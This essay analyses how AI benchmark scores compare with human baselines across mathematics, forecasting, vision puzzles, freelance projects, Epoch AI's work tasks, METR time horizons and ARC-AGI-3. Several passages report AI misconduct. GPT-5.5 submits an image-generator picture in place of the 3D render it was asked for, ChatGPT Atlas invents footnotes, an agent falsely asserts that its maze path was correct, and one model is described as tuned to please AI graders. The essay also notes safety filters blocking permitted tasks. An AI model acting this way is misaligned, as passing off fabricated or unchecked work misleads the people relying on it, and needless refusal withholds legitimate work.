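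The AI side of the ratio is misleading too, because it counts calendar time. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars on Navier-Stokes, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). If all the agents ran for the full week, they did about 190 agent-years of work. If 20 mathematicians had worked on the problem full time since 2000, they would have done 520 person-years of work, and the ratio would fall from 1,400 to less than 3. With 200 mathematicians, it would be 27. Nobody knows how many mathematicians actually worked on it, so the ratio could be in this range or outside it.

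AI systems also start from what people have already worked out. Martin Hairer, a mathematician at the Swiss university EPFL, told NPR that everyone agreed Navier-Stokes would be the next of the seven Millennium Prize Problems to fall. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that someone had solved two of them, and such rumours help because they suggest that a solution is within reach. Six weeks is also a generous figure for the Riemann hypothesis, because the work began from OpenAI's announcement of 6 October and Claude had already tried the problem in the summer. That attempt failed, but Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that it raised the share of zeros known to satisfy the hypothesis from 41.6% to 67.2%.

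### Counting the failures

Anthropic published that failure, but companies rarely publish theirs. When OpenAI presented ten mathematical results in August 2026, its researcher Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had also tried other major problems without success. eWeek's *OpenAI's New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how many. Ten successes in 12 attempts would be much stronger evidence of ability than ten in 10,000.

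OpenAI did say how many problems it had tried for its next release. On 6 October it published 372 groups of results after posing about 4,000 problems to an internal model, a success rate of 9.3%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) notes that OpenAI described only 63% of the 372 as full solutions, which lowers the rate to about 6%. Another 27% solved special cases. By then OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. They also note that an earlier OpenAI announcement gave a success rate of 45%, so the rate depends heavily on which problems the company chooses.

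Even 6% is remarkable for problems of this kind, but the failed attempts also used computing time. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the computing behind an average result at roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive consumer service. If failed attempts used as much as successful ones, the whole effort took 12,000 hours, or 32 hours per published result and 51 per full solution. That is still very little time for a research result, though it is up to 17 times OpenAI's figure.

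Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Javier Gómez-Serrano and his colleagues tried AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, on 67 problems. AlphaEvolve slightly improved on the best known solution to 23 of them, equalled it on 36 and fell short on 8. Gómez-Serrano said that an expert in the right area might have obtained any one of these results in a few months. This is a more useful comparison than how long a problem has been open, because it estimates how long a person would need if they tried. By that estimate, AlphaEvolve's lead was mainly in throughput, since no single expert could have spent a few months on each of 67 problems in several fields.

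A test is more convincing when the problems are fixed before anyone knows which ones AI can solve. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a benchmark of 68 Erdős problems that were open in August 2026. A system has to prove or disprove each problem in Lean within a fixed budget, and every failure counts. This prevents selective reporting of successes, but the benchmark doesn't give human experts the same problems and budget, so it can't provide a ratio of AI to human performance.

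Selection, in which AI solves the famous problems that happen to suit it, is a weaker explanation for the Riemann hypothesis result. This was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of very powerful AI, thezvi argues. That is a good reason to take the result seriously as evidence of ability, but the ratio is still unsupported, because one success on a problem chosen in advance does not measure the human effort.

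### Forecasting

AI systems and experts are closer in forecasting than in mathematics, at least on the scores that allow a direct comparison. The usual measure is the Brier score. For a single question, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event occurred, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and someone who always gives 50% scores 0.25.

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests language models and people on questions about future events. In October 2025, its superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in earlier tournaments, scored 0.081 and the best model, GPT-4.5, scored 0.101, where lower is better. That is about the difference between a forecaster who always gives a 72% probability to the outcome that then happens and one who always gives 68%. From the trend, the institute expected models to match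 the superforecasters around November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Models have improved a great deal in the more than a year since those scores, so they may well have caught up.

Neither human forecasters nor Claude expected the Riemann proof so soon. Superforecasters had put the chance of a solution to another Millennium problem by the end of 2026 at 10%, according to Understanding AI. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected a proof of the Riemann hypothesis around 2035, and Tao had suggested 2050 only weeks before. Claude, asked about a 40-day window, gave a probability of 0.05% and described anything above 0.5% as badly miscalibrated. Its Brier score would be 0.999, worse than the superforecasters' 0.81, although its question was much narrower. One surprising event isn't enough to rank forecasters, because a tenth of the events that a perfectly calibrated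 forecaster rates at 10% will happen.

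## Where do AI systems still do worse than people?

AI systems still do worse than people on some picture puzzles that take a person half a minute, and on most freelance projects that clients pay for. The same models can do very well on tasks that look much harder. In November 2026, a reporter gave Claude Opus 5.5 all 74 English reading and mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam, which students spend years preparing for. It got every one right and later estimated that it had taken less than five minutes, according to The Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math* (2026). The free version of Perplexity, another AI tool, got 71 right, made one mistake, and left two questions blank because it could not reliably read the chart in one and the graph of a function in the other.

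### Easy questions about pictures

On *Humanity's First Exam* in November 2026, the five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% of single answers right but passed only 85.8% of the question families. Each family has four variants, and to pass it a model must answer all four correctly on each of four tries, 16 correct answers in all. All five models could still solve each of the 136 families within four tries.

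It is unclear whether people would do better. Kelly and colleagues chose tasks that most people can complete, but people also make mistakes. Someone who answered 97% of questions correctly and made errors at random would pass only 61% of the families (0.97¹⁶). The models' errors are less random. Questions that test visual perception produced 73% of the wrong answers, and letting the models reason for longer helped much less with pictures than with text.

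ActiveVision, the July 2026 benchmark, is much stronger evidence, because people took the same test. Zhang and colleagues measured 10.6% for GPT-5.5 and 96.1% for three people. The three needed only about 34 seconds per question, and the lowest score among them was 94.1%. The questions require scanning a whole picture, following a line through it or comparing small details in different places. GPT-5.5 scored zero on 11 of the 17 kinds of question.

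Models miss a larger share of items when a picture contains more of them to count. When they have to follow a path and list what lies along it, they usually go wrong within the first two steps, and no model completed any of these lists correctly. When they compare two panels, they tend to answer that nothing differs. Raising GPT-5.5's reasoning effort from none to the maximum increased the cost per question nearly a hundredfold and raised the model's score from 2 correct answers to 9. It also got 2 right without seeing the pictures.

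Writing programs to analyse the images raised Claude Fable 5's score from 3.5% to 50.6%, the highest score among the three coding agents. But the agents took 12 to 15 minutes per question, about 25 times as long as people. The programs also made errors that the agents missed. In one maze, an agent's program classified a shadowed hedge as a corridor and drew a path through it. The agent looked at the path, stated that it never crossed a hedge, and submitted the wrong answer.

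Zhang's team tested no model newer than Fable 5, but *HumanSightBench*, from November 2026, includes GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark's 2,876 questions are meant to be easy for anyone, such as how many eggs three trays can hold. Each question was included only if three people independently got it right. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, answering 65.6% of the questions correctly in at least one of three tries. It scored 83.4% on fine visual differences but only 27.5% on counting. Newer models therefore still have trouble with some of the same things, although the questions are different and the two scores are not directly comparable.

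### Projects that a client would accept

The Remote Labor Index (RLI), developed by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, tests AI agents on whole freelance projects, including architecture, animation, audio, data analysis and web applications. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with what a paid professional delivered. The agent's score is the share of projects on which its work is at least as good as the professional's.

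When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, scored 2.5% and the worst, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.8% (Jones, 2025, *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*). By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The published scores are consistent with a set of 240 projects, which would mean that Manus succeeded on 6 and Claude Fable 5 on 38.

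Some of that increase came from better resources and feedback. The newer agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and, where needed, a GPU. A second agent reviewed the work like a demanding client and sent it back for changes. Fable 5 could also spend $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other models, because its tokens cost more.

One brief called for a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone. Fable 5's version was much better than those of earlier models, but the prongs holding the stone were crude. For a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 built a 3D model that was misshapen and had no textures. Instead of rendering it, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture made with an image generator.

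The standard is harder to meet than it may seem. The index has no score for a second professional, but if two professionals were equally good and the judges always picked a winner, each would beat the other only half the time. Counting ties as successes would raise that share. Fable 5's 15.8% should therefore be compared with a figure between 50% and 100%, and it is far below even the bottom of that range.

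The score also depends on human judges. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it until it agreed with people about the overall success rate of earlier models. The AI judge then gave GPT-5.5 a success rate of 17.9%, compared with 6.25% from human judges, and Opus 4.8 a rate of 18.8%, compared with 8.33%. It ranked the models correctly but had trouble operating the professional software needed to inspect their work. Catching the bathroom picture, for instance, required opening the 3D file.

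Other tests of long assignments are harder to compare with human work. Agents' Last Exam tests models on professional tasks with many steps. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.5 percentage points higher than Claude Fable 5.2 and 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). The scores include partial credit for unfinished work, and Fable's score covers only 113 of the 122 tasks. These gaps between models do not show how far any of them is from a competent professional.

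GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, has 206 tasks in 11 fields. When it came out on 2 November 2026, the best model completed 12% of the work, and nearly every model scored zero in finance and law, according to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*. In one finance task, a fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the model has to find the relevant facts in roughly 2,000 files. The default limit is eight hours per task. A junior analyst might also fail under those conditions, so the 12% score does not show that people do better.

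Some models can score low on tasks they are able to do because their safety filters block requests about hacking or dangerous biology. SemiAnalysis noted that these filters lowered scores in cybersecurity, biology and alignment.

### Trying to automate a research institute

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, has tested whether models can do its own staff's jobs. In the first test, in February 2026, the researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks from his work and judged whether he would use the results (*How close is AI to taking my job?*, 2026).

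Ho first asked Claude Code to rebuild an interactive website for an economic model with more than 40 parameters. The site worked, but many of its predictions differed greatly from the original's. He then asked Claude Opus 4.5 to write an article from survey data. The draft left out some of the survey questions. Ho made about 40 comments, but they fixed only some of the problems, and he would have preferred to start again. The last task, copying a finished article into two publishing systems, takes Ho about two hours, and he calls it mostly boring grunt work. ChatGPT Atlas copied the main text into one of the systems but made up the footnotes.

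Epoch then turned this into a larger test with 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted the tasks, and staff graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of an employee. In October, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

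Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra also averaged 65%, while Fable 5.2 averaged 82%. None of the six models met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level Epoch expects of a contractor on one task, analysing a data center.

Models can average 82% without fully succeeding at any task because the score gives credit for each part of the work that meets the standard. An article can have good charts, correct figures and clear prose, and still be unusable because it misses the main finding. The models struggled to pick out the key findings in research tasks. They also reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and preferred their own work to better work by people.

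GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are roughly tied on Epoch's index of benchmark scores, but they differed by 17 points on real work. The size of that difference is uncertain because there were only 11 equally weighted tasks, so a single task can move the average by up to nine points. The graders may also have been biased, since they were judging systems that could take over their own jobs.

### Missing information, weak vision or too many steps?

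Missing context plausibly explains many of AI systems' failures at work. Someone who has been in a job for two years knows things that are mostly not written down, such as which files are out of date and what the boss dislikes. Transformer's *AI models are getting really good at things you do at work* reported in 2025 that models did well on GDPval when the prompt contained everything they needed, and less well in occupations that require inferring what a client wants but hasn't stated. The best evidence for this explanation comes from the building engineers' projects discussed earlier, where detailed requests raised the agents' success rate from 5% to 76%.

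However, more context does not always help. Claude had a great deal of information about what Ho wanted from his 40 comments, but the article was still not good enough. Missing context also cannot explain the results on ActiveVision, where everything a model needs is in the picture.

Weak vision explains those results much better, and probably much of the trouble with freelance projects too. A ring designer has to see that the prongs look wrong, and most professional software requires looking at a screen. In Ho's copying task, Claude clicked on a menu and then reported that it had not opened, although Ho could see it opening. Epoch AI also cites METR's finding that the time horizon of AI agents (the length of task they can complete) is 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than in METR's headline results. A 100-fold reduction would shorten a five-hour time horizon to three minutes.

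The models' poor judgement, particularly of their own work, is a better explanation than poor vision for the faults that Epoch found, because poor vision would not make them reuse old ideas. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were too optimistic about what they had produced, so it added the second agent as a critic. A model that rates its own draft above a better one is less likely to keep improving it.

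The blogger Zvi describes something similar in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. He thinks GPT-6.2 Astra can solve extremely hard problems and is good at producing what an AI grader will like, but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one user's impression, though it fits the model's result at Epoch.

On the RLI, agents did about as well on projects that had taken professionals a long time as on short ones, and perhaps slightly better. Project length therefore doesn't seem to explain their failures, even though small errors can accumulate over the steps of a project as they do over the items of a list. Agents failed at some quick jobs, such as transcribing music or trying out a video game, but took only minutes to finish some digital art and programming that would have taken a person hours.

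The RLI result is weaker evidence than it looks, because a project that takes a person many hours may not require many steps from an agent, and a modest trend would be hard to see with so few successes. The Center for AI Safety accepts that longer tasks are harder for AI in some fields, including programming. Still, ActiveVision also suggests that accumulating errors alone don't explain the failures. Models typically lose a path almost at once, rather than following it correctly for a while first, as they would if errors were building up.

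### Tasks chosen because models fail them

Another possible explanation is that some benchmarks make models look worse than they are. Their developers often discard questions that models can already answer, because those questions would not distinguish one model from another. The remaining questions are the ones the models got wrong.

The effect can be very large. Suppose a model attempts 1,000 easy questions. It always gets 900 right, gets 50 right half the time and always gets 50 wrong, so its true score is 92.5%. A developer runs the model once and keeps only the 75 questions it fails, which are the 50 it always gets wrong and about 25 of those it gets right half the time. If the model tries those 75 again, it will get about 12 or 13 right, a score of 17%. If a company instead kept only the 925 questions the model got right and ran them again, it could advertise a score of about 98.6%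 for the same model.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions meant to be as hard as possible. Experts made more than 70,000 submissions, and the organisers rejected every question that the AI models of the time could answer. About 13,000 questions survived this step, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026), so the screening removed roughly four fifths of the submissions. The best model scored 8.3% on the final 2,500. The University of Sydney (2026) attributes the first scores being so much lower than on other tests to this screening.

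The benchmarks in this section differ a good deal in how much their developers selected for failure:

| Test and date of score | How tasks were selected | Best AI score | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Humanity's Last Exam*, February 2026 | models of the time had to fail every question | 48.4% | about 90%, experts in their own fields |
| *HumanSightBench*, November 2026 | people had to succeed, then questions too easy for models came out | 65.6% in three tries | 100% by design |
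| *Humanity's First Exam*, November 2026 | one of five older models had to fail the first question of each family at least once in four tries | 96% to 98% on one try | most people can answer |
| ActiveVision, July 2026 | a program generated every question, with no filter for failure | 10.6% | 96.1% |
| Remote Labor Index, mid-2026 | commissioned freelance projects | 15.8% | professionals set the standard |
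| Epoch AI's tasks, November 2026 | work that staff do regularly | 82% | employees set the standard |

The way questions were selected is a serious problem for *HumanSightBench*. Its developers first removed questions that people found difficult and then those that models found easy, which guaranteed a gap between people and models. GPT-6 Astra's score of 65.6% therefore does not mean that it fails a third of the easy visual questions people meet in daily life. Comparing abilities within the benchmark is more informative. For example, the model does much worse at counting than at spotting fine differences.

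*Humanity's First Exam* selected questions that models failed too, and Kelly and colleagues also required each failure to have "shock value". But they used models available in May and June 2026, and by November the best models got nearly everything right on a single try. Choosing questions that one generation of models fails has much less effect on the next generation's scores, unless both have the same weaknesses.

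It is a poor explanation for ActiveVision. Zhang and colleagues did design the 17 kinds of question around an ability they suspected models lacked, so the benchmark does not show how common such tasks are. But nobody picked the individual questions for being difficult, and GPT-5.5 still failed 76 of 85. Selection also does little to explain the RLI and Epoch's November results, because both use work that people were doing anyway. (Ho's three tasks in February are different, since he chose ones he expected to be relatively difficult for AI.)

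Benchmarks can also be biased in favour of AI. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that developers prefer tasks that a program can mark as right or wrong, and so leave out the messier parts of real work. Hong and colleagues add that companies sometimes train models for a particular benchmark. Both biases probably exist in the field at once, which may be why a model can look superhuman on one set of tasks and incompetent on another.

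The choice of fields can change a benchmark's result. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, explain that they left out fields such as government and real estate because they wanted to measure AI where it is most economically valuable. But Transformer reported that Claude Opus 4.1 did particularly well on GDPval in sectors including government, so leaving government out may have lowered the overall GDPx score.

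### How quickly the scores rise

All of these results may soon be out of date. The best score on *Humanity's Last Exam* rose from 8.3% to 48.4% in just over a year. On *HumanSightBench*, GPT-6 Astra answered 27.5% of the counting questions correctly, compared with 10.7% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 65.4% of the colour questions, compared with 37.2%. Mantell and Stewart report that the best models went from struggling at the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning more than 90% of games at its basic difficulty in six months.

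Some benchmarks will never show that the gap has closed. In *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, Google reported significant progress by models over the previous six months and invited the public to submit everyday questions that models still get wrong. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, but if developers keep adding questions that models get wrong, the test will always contain failures, however rare they become.

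It is harder to predict when AI agents will be able to do most freelance projects. The top score on the RLI rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight months, a factor of 6.3. Percentages usually rise more slowly as they approach their limit, so it makes more sense to extrapolate the odds of success than the score itself. The odds improved from about 39 to 1 against to 5.3 to 1 against, a factor of 7.3, and the same improvement over another eight months would bring the score to 58%. Extrapolating the score itself would give 100%. Both calculations wrongly assume that the past increase came from the models alone.

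Progress has also been uneven. Between October and November, the best score on Epoch's tasks rose by 17 points, but all of that gain came from Claude. OpenAI's new model scored the same as its old one, even though it gained 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam. The remaining weaknesses may also be getting harder to describe. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* calls Fable 5.2 almost an AGI, if AGI is limited to intellectual work on a computer, but still finds it well behind people in parts of many tasks. The gaps it describes no longer consist of simple errors or made-up facts.

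In February, Ho put AI's chance of success by the end of 2026 at 10% for the website, 5% for the article and 10% for copying it into the publishing systems. The November results fit those low odds, although the tasks were different. He gave AI a 50% chance of succeeding at the website by late 2027, at the copying by mid-2028 and at the article by late 2028 or early 2029.

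## How was human performance measured?

How well people do on a test depends on who they are, what they are allowed to use and what counts as a failure, so a human baseline can mislead as easily as an AI score. Several of the baselines described so far also come from very few people or tasks. ActiveVision tested three people, and the human score of 20% on WideSearch comes from only 20 tasks. If those tasks were a random sample, the true human success rate could plausibly be from about 8% to 42%.

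### Who took the test

Readers can allow for a weak baseline only if they know how it was made. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of models' abilities in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part, their qualifications and how the developer recruited them. It also asks them to describe what resources the participants could use and how their test differed from the AI's. If there was no human comparison, it asks developers to explain why and give another reference point, such as experts' judgement. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three leading models' reports from spring 2025 with the standard and found noticeable differences.

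Researchers at Google DeepMind want to decide in advance which people AI systems are compared with. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) divides intelligence into ten faculties, such as memory, attention and social cognition, and proposes testing each with tasks that neither the AI system nor its developers have seen. A large, demographically representative sample of adults who have finished at least upper secondary school would do the same tasks with the same instructions, answer format and tools. The result would be the percentage of people that the system outperforms on each faculty.

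How well an AI system compares with humans depends heavily on which humans are sampled. Suppose a system scores 70 on a test of medical knowledge, where the typical adult scores 30 and the typical doctor 85. It would outscore nearly everyone in the DeepMind sample but score below most doctors. Both comparisons are valid, but a hospital would care only about the comparison with doctors.

A representative sample also gives little evidence about the very best people. In a sample of 1,000 adults, only ten are above the 99th percentile, and probably none of them is a leading mathematician. Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that even a highly representative sample is unlikely to capture everything people can do. Their proposal would therefore give good evidence that an AI system is better than most educated adults, but not that it is better than every human.

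### How METR turns human time into a time horizon

METR uses people in a different way. It treats the time they need as a measure of how hard a task is, then works out how hard a task an AI agent can do. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it should succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

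1. Skilled people attempt each task against the clock. They work in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and have about five years' relevant experience on average. They generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents.
2. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which means multiplying *n* times together and taking the *n*th root. If three people need one, two and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours. A fourth person who gives up has no effect on it.
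3. Each agent attempts every task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. METR fits a curve to the agent's results and reads off the task length at which it crosses 50%.

The curve is a logistic one, which falls from near 100% on very short tasks towards zero on very long ones. The predicted chance of success on a task that takes people time *t* is

p(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β)

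where *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the formula gives one half. Setting it to 80% gives a time horizon of *h* × (1/4)^(1/β).

For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, *h* was about 12 hours and β about 0.6, so its 80% time horizon was about 70 minutes. Someone who needs the agent to succeed 80% of the time can therefore rely on it for tasks about a tenth as long as *h*.

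*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives time horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, three hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Opus 4.6. The time horizon doubled seven and a half times in the 35 months from GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, or once every 4.7 months. METR's own estimates of the doubling time, from January 2026, were 196 days for models since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024.

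A 12-hour time horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the agent works. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The agent's even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, and its chance on a particular task can be much higher or lower. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

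METR wants tasks in which each step depends on the last, such as debugging a complex system where every fix reveals a new problem. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because many people could do them at the same time.

### How reliable are the human times?

METR has measured human times for most of its tasks, but for few of the long ones, which matter most for today's models. In January 2026, it had measured times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that it expected to take people eight hours or more, and estimates for the other 26. The time limit for people may be one reason. *Review: Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains that people failed a task if they gave up, submitted a wrong answer or ran out of time after eight hours, while the models had no time limit.

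*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that 29% of the 228 tasks use an expert's estimate instead of a measured time. METR compared such estimates with measured times where it had both, and found that 80% of the estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. A task listed at 12 hours might therefore take three hours or 48. Single measured attempts are only a little more accurate, with 80% within a factor of three.

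Tasks rank as the longest partly because they are long and partly because someone overestimated them, so their listed times are probably too high on average. METR calculates that correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's time horizon by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

Counting failed human attempts pushes the result the other way. If a tester gives up on a task after six hours, finishing it would probably have taken longer, but METR's average leaves the attempt out. The average therefore understates how long the task takes people, and so understates the time horizon of an AI system that can do it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis of METR's data by the pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), found that taking failed attempts into account raises the AI systems' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

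METR also counts agents' failures, although it leaves people's failures out when it estimates how long a task takes. Suppose ten people attempt a task, four finish in an average of four hours, and six give up. METR lists it as a four-hour task. An agent that also succeeds in four attempts out of ten then falls short of the 50% mark at four hours, although it succeeded just as often as the people.

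METR's testers often failed. A curve fitted to all their attempts puts their chance of success on the longest tasks at about 22%. It also puts their 50% time horizon below GPT-5's, which METR estimated at 2.3 hours at the time. GPT-5 succeeded more often than the testers on tasks of up to about 4.5 hours. If AI is judged against the testers' actual success rates, METR's method understates its performance, because it holds agents to a fixed success rate that the testers didn't reach on longer tasks.

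METR thinks its testers had weak incentives to persevere, so we can't safely conclude that GPT-5 was better than professional programmers at tasks of that length. The comparison is also extremely sensitive to how hard the testers tried. For Claude Opus 4.5, the AI and human curves cross at 444 billion minutes, or about 840,000 years, which would mean that it beat the testers at tasks of any realistic length. If better motivated people had done about twice as well on the longest tasks, the curves would have crossed at 36 minutes.

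### Whose hour is it?

The testers were skilled but new to the code. METR compares them to new employees or freelancers, and thinks its times probably overestimate how long the work would take a professional who knows the project. A task that took a tester two hours might take that professional 30 minutes.

This helps to explain why time horizons look much shorter inside companies. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that in October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Fitting METR's curve to these two figures gives a 50% time horizon of about 2.2 hours, less than a fifth of what METR measured for a model released eight months earlier. In March, the success rates were 23% and 13%, which give a time horizon of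 about 50 minutes.

These calculations are rough because the curve is based on only two points and the human times are OpenAI's estimates. They suggest a doubling time of about five months, which is fairly close to METR's 131 days, although the level differs from METR's much more.

Naam argues from OpenAI's data that METR's chart, and forecasts built on it, greatly overestimate what research tasks AI can do, and that the gap is growing. He finds that OpenAI's internal time horizon at an 80% success rate grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend predicts. He is right that nobody should read METR's figure as the length of job to hand over to AI at work. But part of the gap comes from how much work a human hour represents. If OpenAI estimated times for its own researchers, who know their code, then an hour in its data contains more work than an hour in METR's.

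The remaining difference probably comes from the tasks themselves. METR's are self-contained and can be marked by a program, while research at OpenAI is messy and depends on judgement. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that this flaw is so serious that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace knowledge workers. He also objects that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its peers. But this objection may work against his conclusion. Most of METR's testers attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and if they were unusually quick, the listed times are too short and the AI time horizons too low.

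According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks in a November update. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In another, the models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

### Running out of hard tasks

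To measure an agent's time horizon, METR needs tasks that the agent fails as well as tasks it can do. By early 2026 it was running out of tasks that agents failed. The confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and in a post that Lee quotes, METR's David Rein stressed that the figure is "extremely noisy". When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that any figure above 16 hours was unreliable. The need for harder tasks explains the November update, but even there Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in the full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

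With so few difficult tasks, small choices in the analysis have large effects. METR revised its set of tasks in January 2026, which raised GPT-5's time horizon by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. In March, METR corrected a mistake that had made its curves too shallow, and the 50% time horizons of recent models fell by up to 20%. Opus 4.6's time horizon drops from 12 hours to just over seven if METR leaves out the tasks whose descriptions and solutions are public. Almost all of that change comes from a few machine-learning tasks that the model did very well on, and METR found no sign that it had memorised them.

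Correcting a model's failures on easy tasks can lower its 50% time horizon. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes into successes, its 50% time horizon fell from 12 hours to nine. Failures on easy tasks flatten the fitted curve, so removing them can make the curve fall more steeply and cross 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% time horizon nearly doubled, as one would expect from a more reliable agent.

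Nguyen and Fithian used METR's data to estimate how difficulty for AI grows with the time a task takes humans, whereas METR assumes that each doubling of that time adds the same amount of difficulty. They found that difficulty hardly rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute to a 30-minute time horizon was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

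Most of these problems affect the growth rate less than the individual figures. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the usual difference between testers would move every time horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all human times were twice what they should be, every AI system's time horizon would double, but the ratio between one system and the next would stay the same, and so would the growth rate. An error that grows with the length of the task would change the trend. This could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for such an error with the public data.

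### Counting moves

ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark in which agents explore unfamiliar game-like environments, compares people and AI by the number of actions they take. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), by the ARC Prize Foundation, describes an unusually thorough human baseline. The foundation tested 486 members of the public on 414 candidate environments at a centre in San Francisco, without telling them the rules or the goal. It paid them $115 to $140 per session, plus $5 for each environment they solved.

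For each level, the foundation ranks the people who completed it by how few actions they took. The baseline is the upper-median performer, for instance the third best of five. If that person took *h* actions and the AI system took *a*, the system's score for the level is

min(1.15, h/a)²

An AI system that needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many would score 1%, though the foundation stops a run at five times the human median. Later levels count for more than earlier ones, and the system scores zero on any level it doesn't finish.

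A typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100%, even though the foundation reports that people can solve 100% of the environments. Ten people attempted each environment, and it could enter the benchmark if at least two finished it. Suppose five of the ten complete a level, in 20, 24, 30, 45 and 60 actions. The baseline is 30, so the last two score 44% and 25%, and the five who didn't finish score zero. The average across all ten is about 40%. An AI system that scores 70% could therefore be ahead of most of the people who took the test.

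In March 2026, the best model scored 0.5%. By November, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 100% with a harness adapted to OpenAI's models and 70.3% with the standard one, according to ARC Prize. A score of 70.3% would mean it took about 19% more actions than the baseline, if it finished every level equally efficiently.

The standard set-up gives a model five short sentences of instructions and no tools. The model carries only its last reply into the next turn, so it loses anything it didn't write there. GPT-6 Astra had improved by about as much with a harness that preserved its reasoning between requests.

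The foundation has good reason to be wary of harnesses. It hired researchers to build some around three public environments, then tried them on others. With a harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% in one environment but stayed at 0% in another. The harness had apparently supplied a strategy that suited some games, so the people who wrote it deserved part of the credit. The foundation wants its official scores to resemble those of a person who arrives at the test centre with no preparation.

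Burnell and colleagues, by contrast, would test an AI system together with its built-in tools, because that is what people will use, although they admit that this is like concluding that a person becomes more intelligent when given a calculator. For memory, their approach seems fairer. A person at the test centre can remember why they pressed a button five moves ago without writing it down. A harness that preserves a model's reasoning gives it the same advantage without telling it anything about the games, whereas a harness that contains a strategy is closer to coaching.

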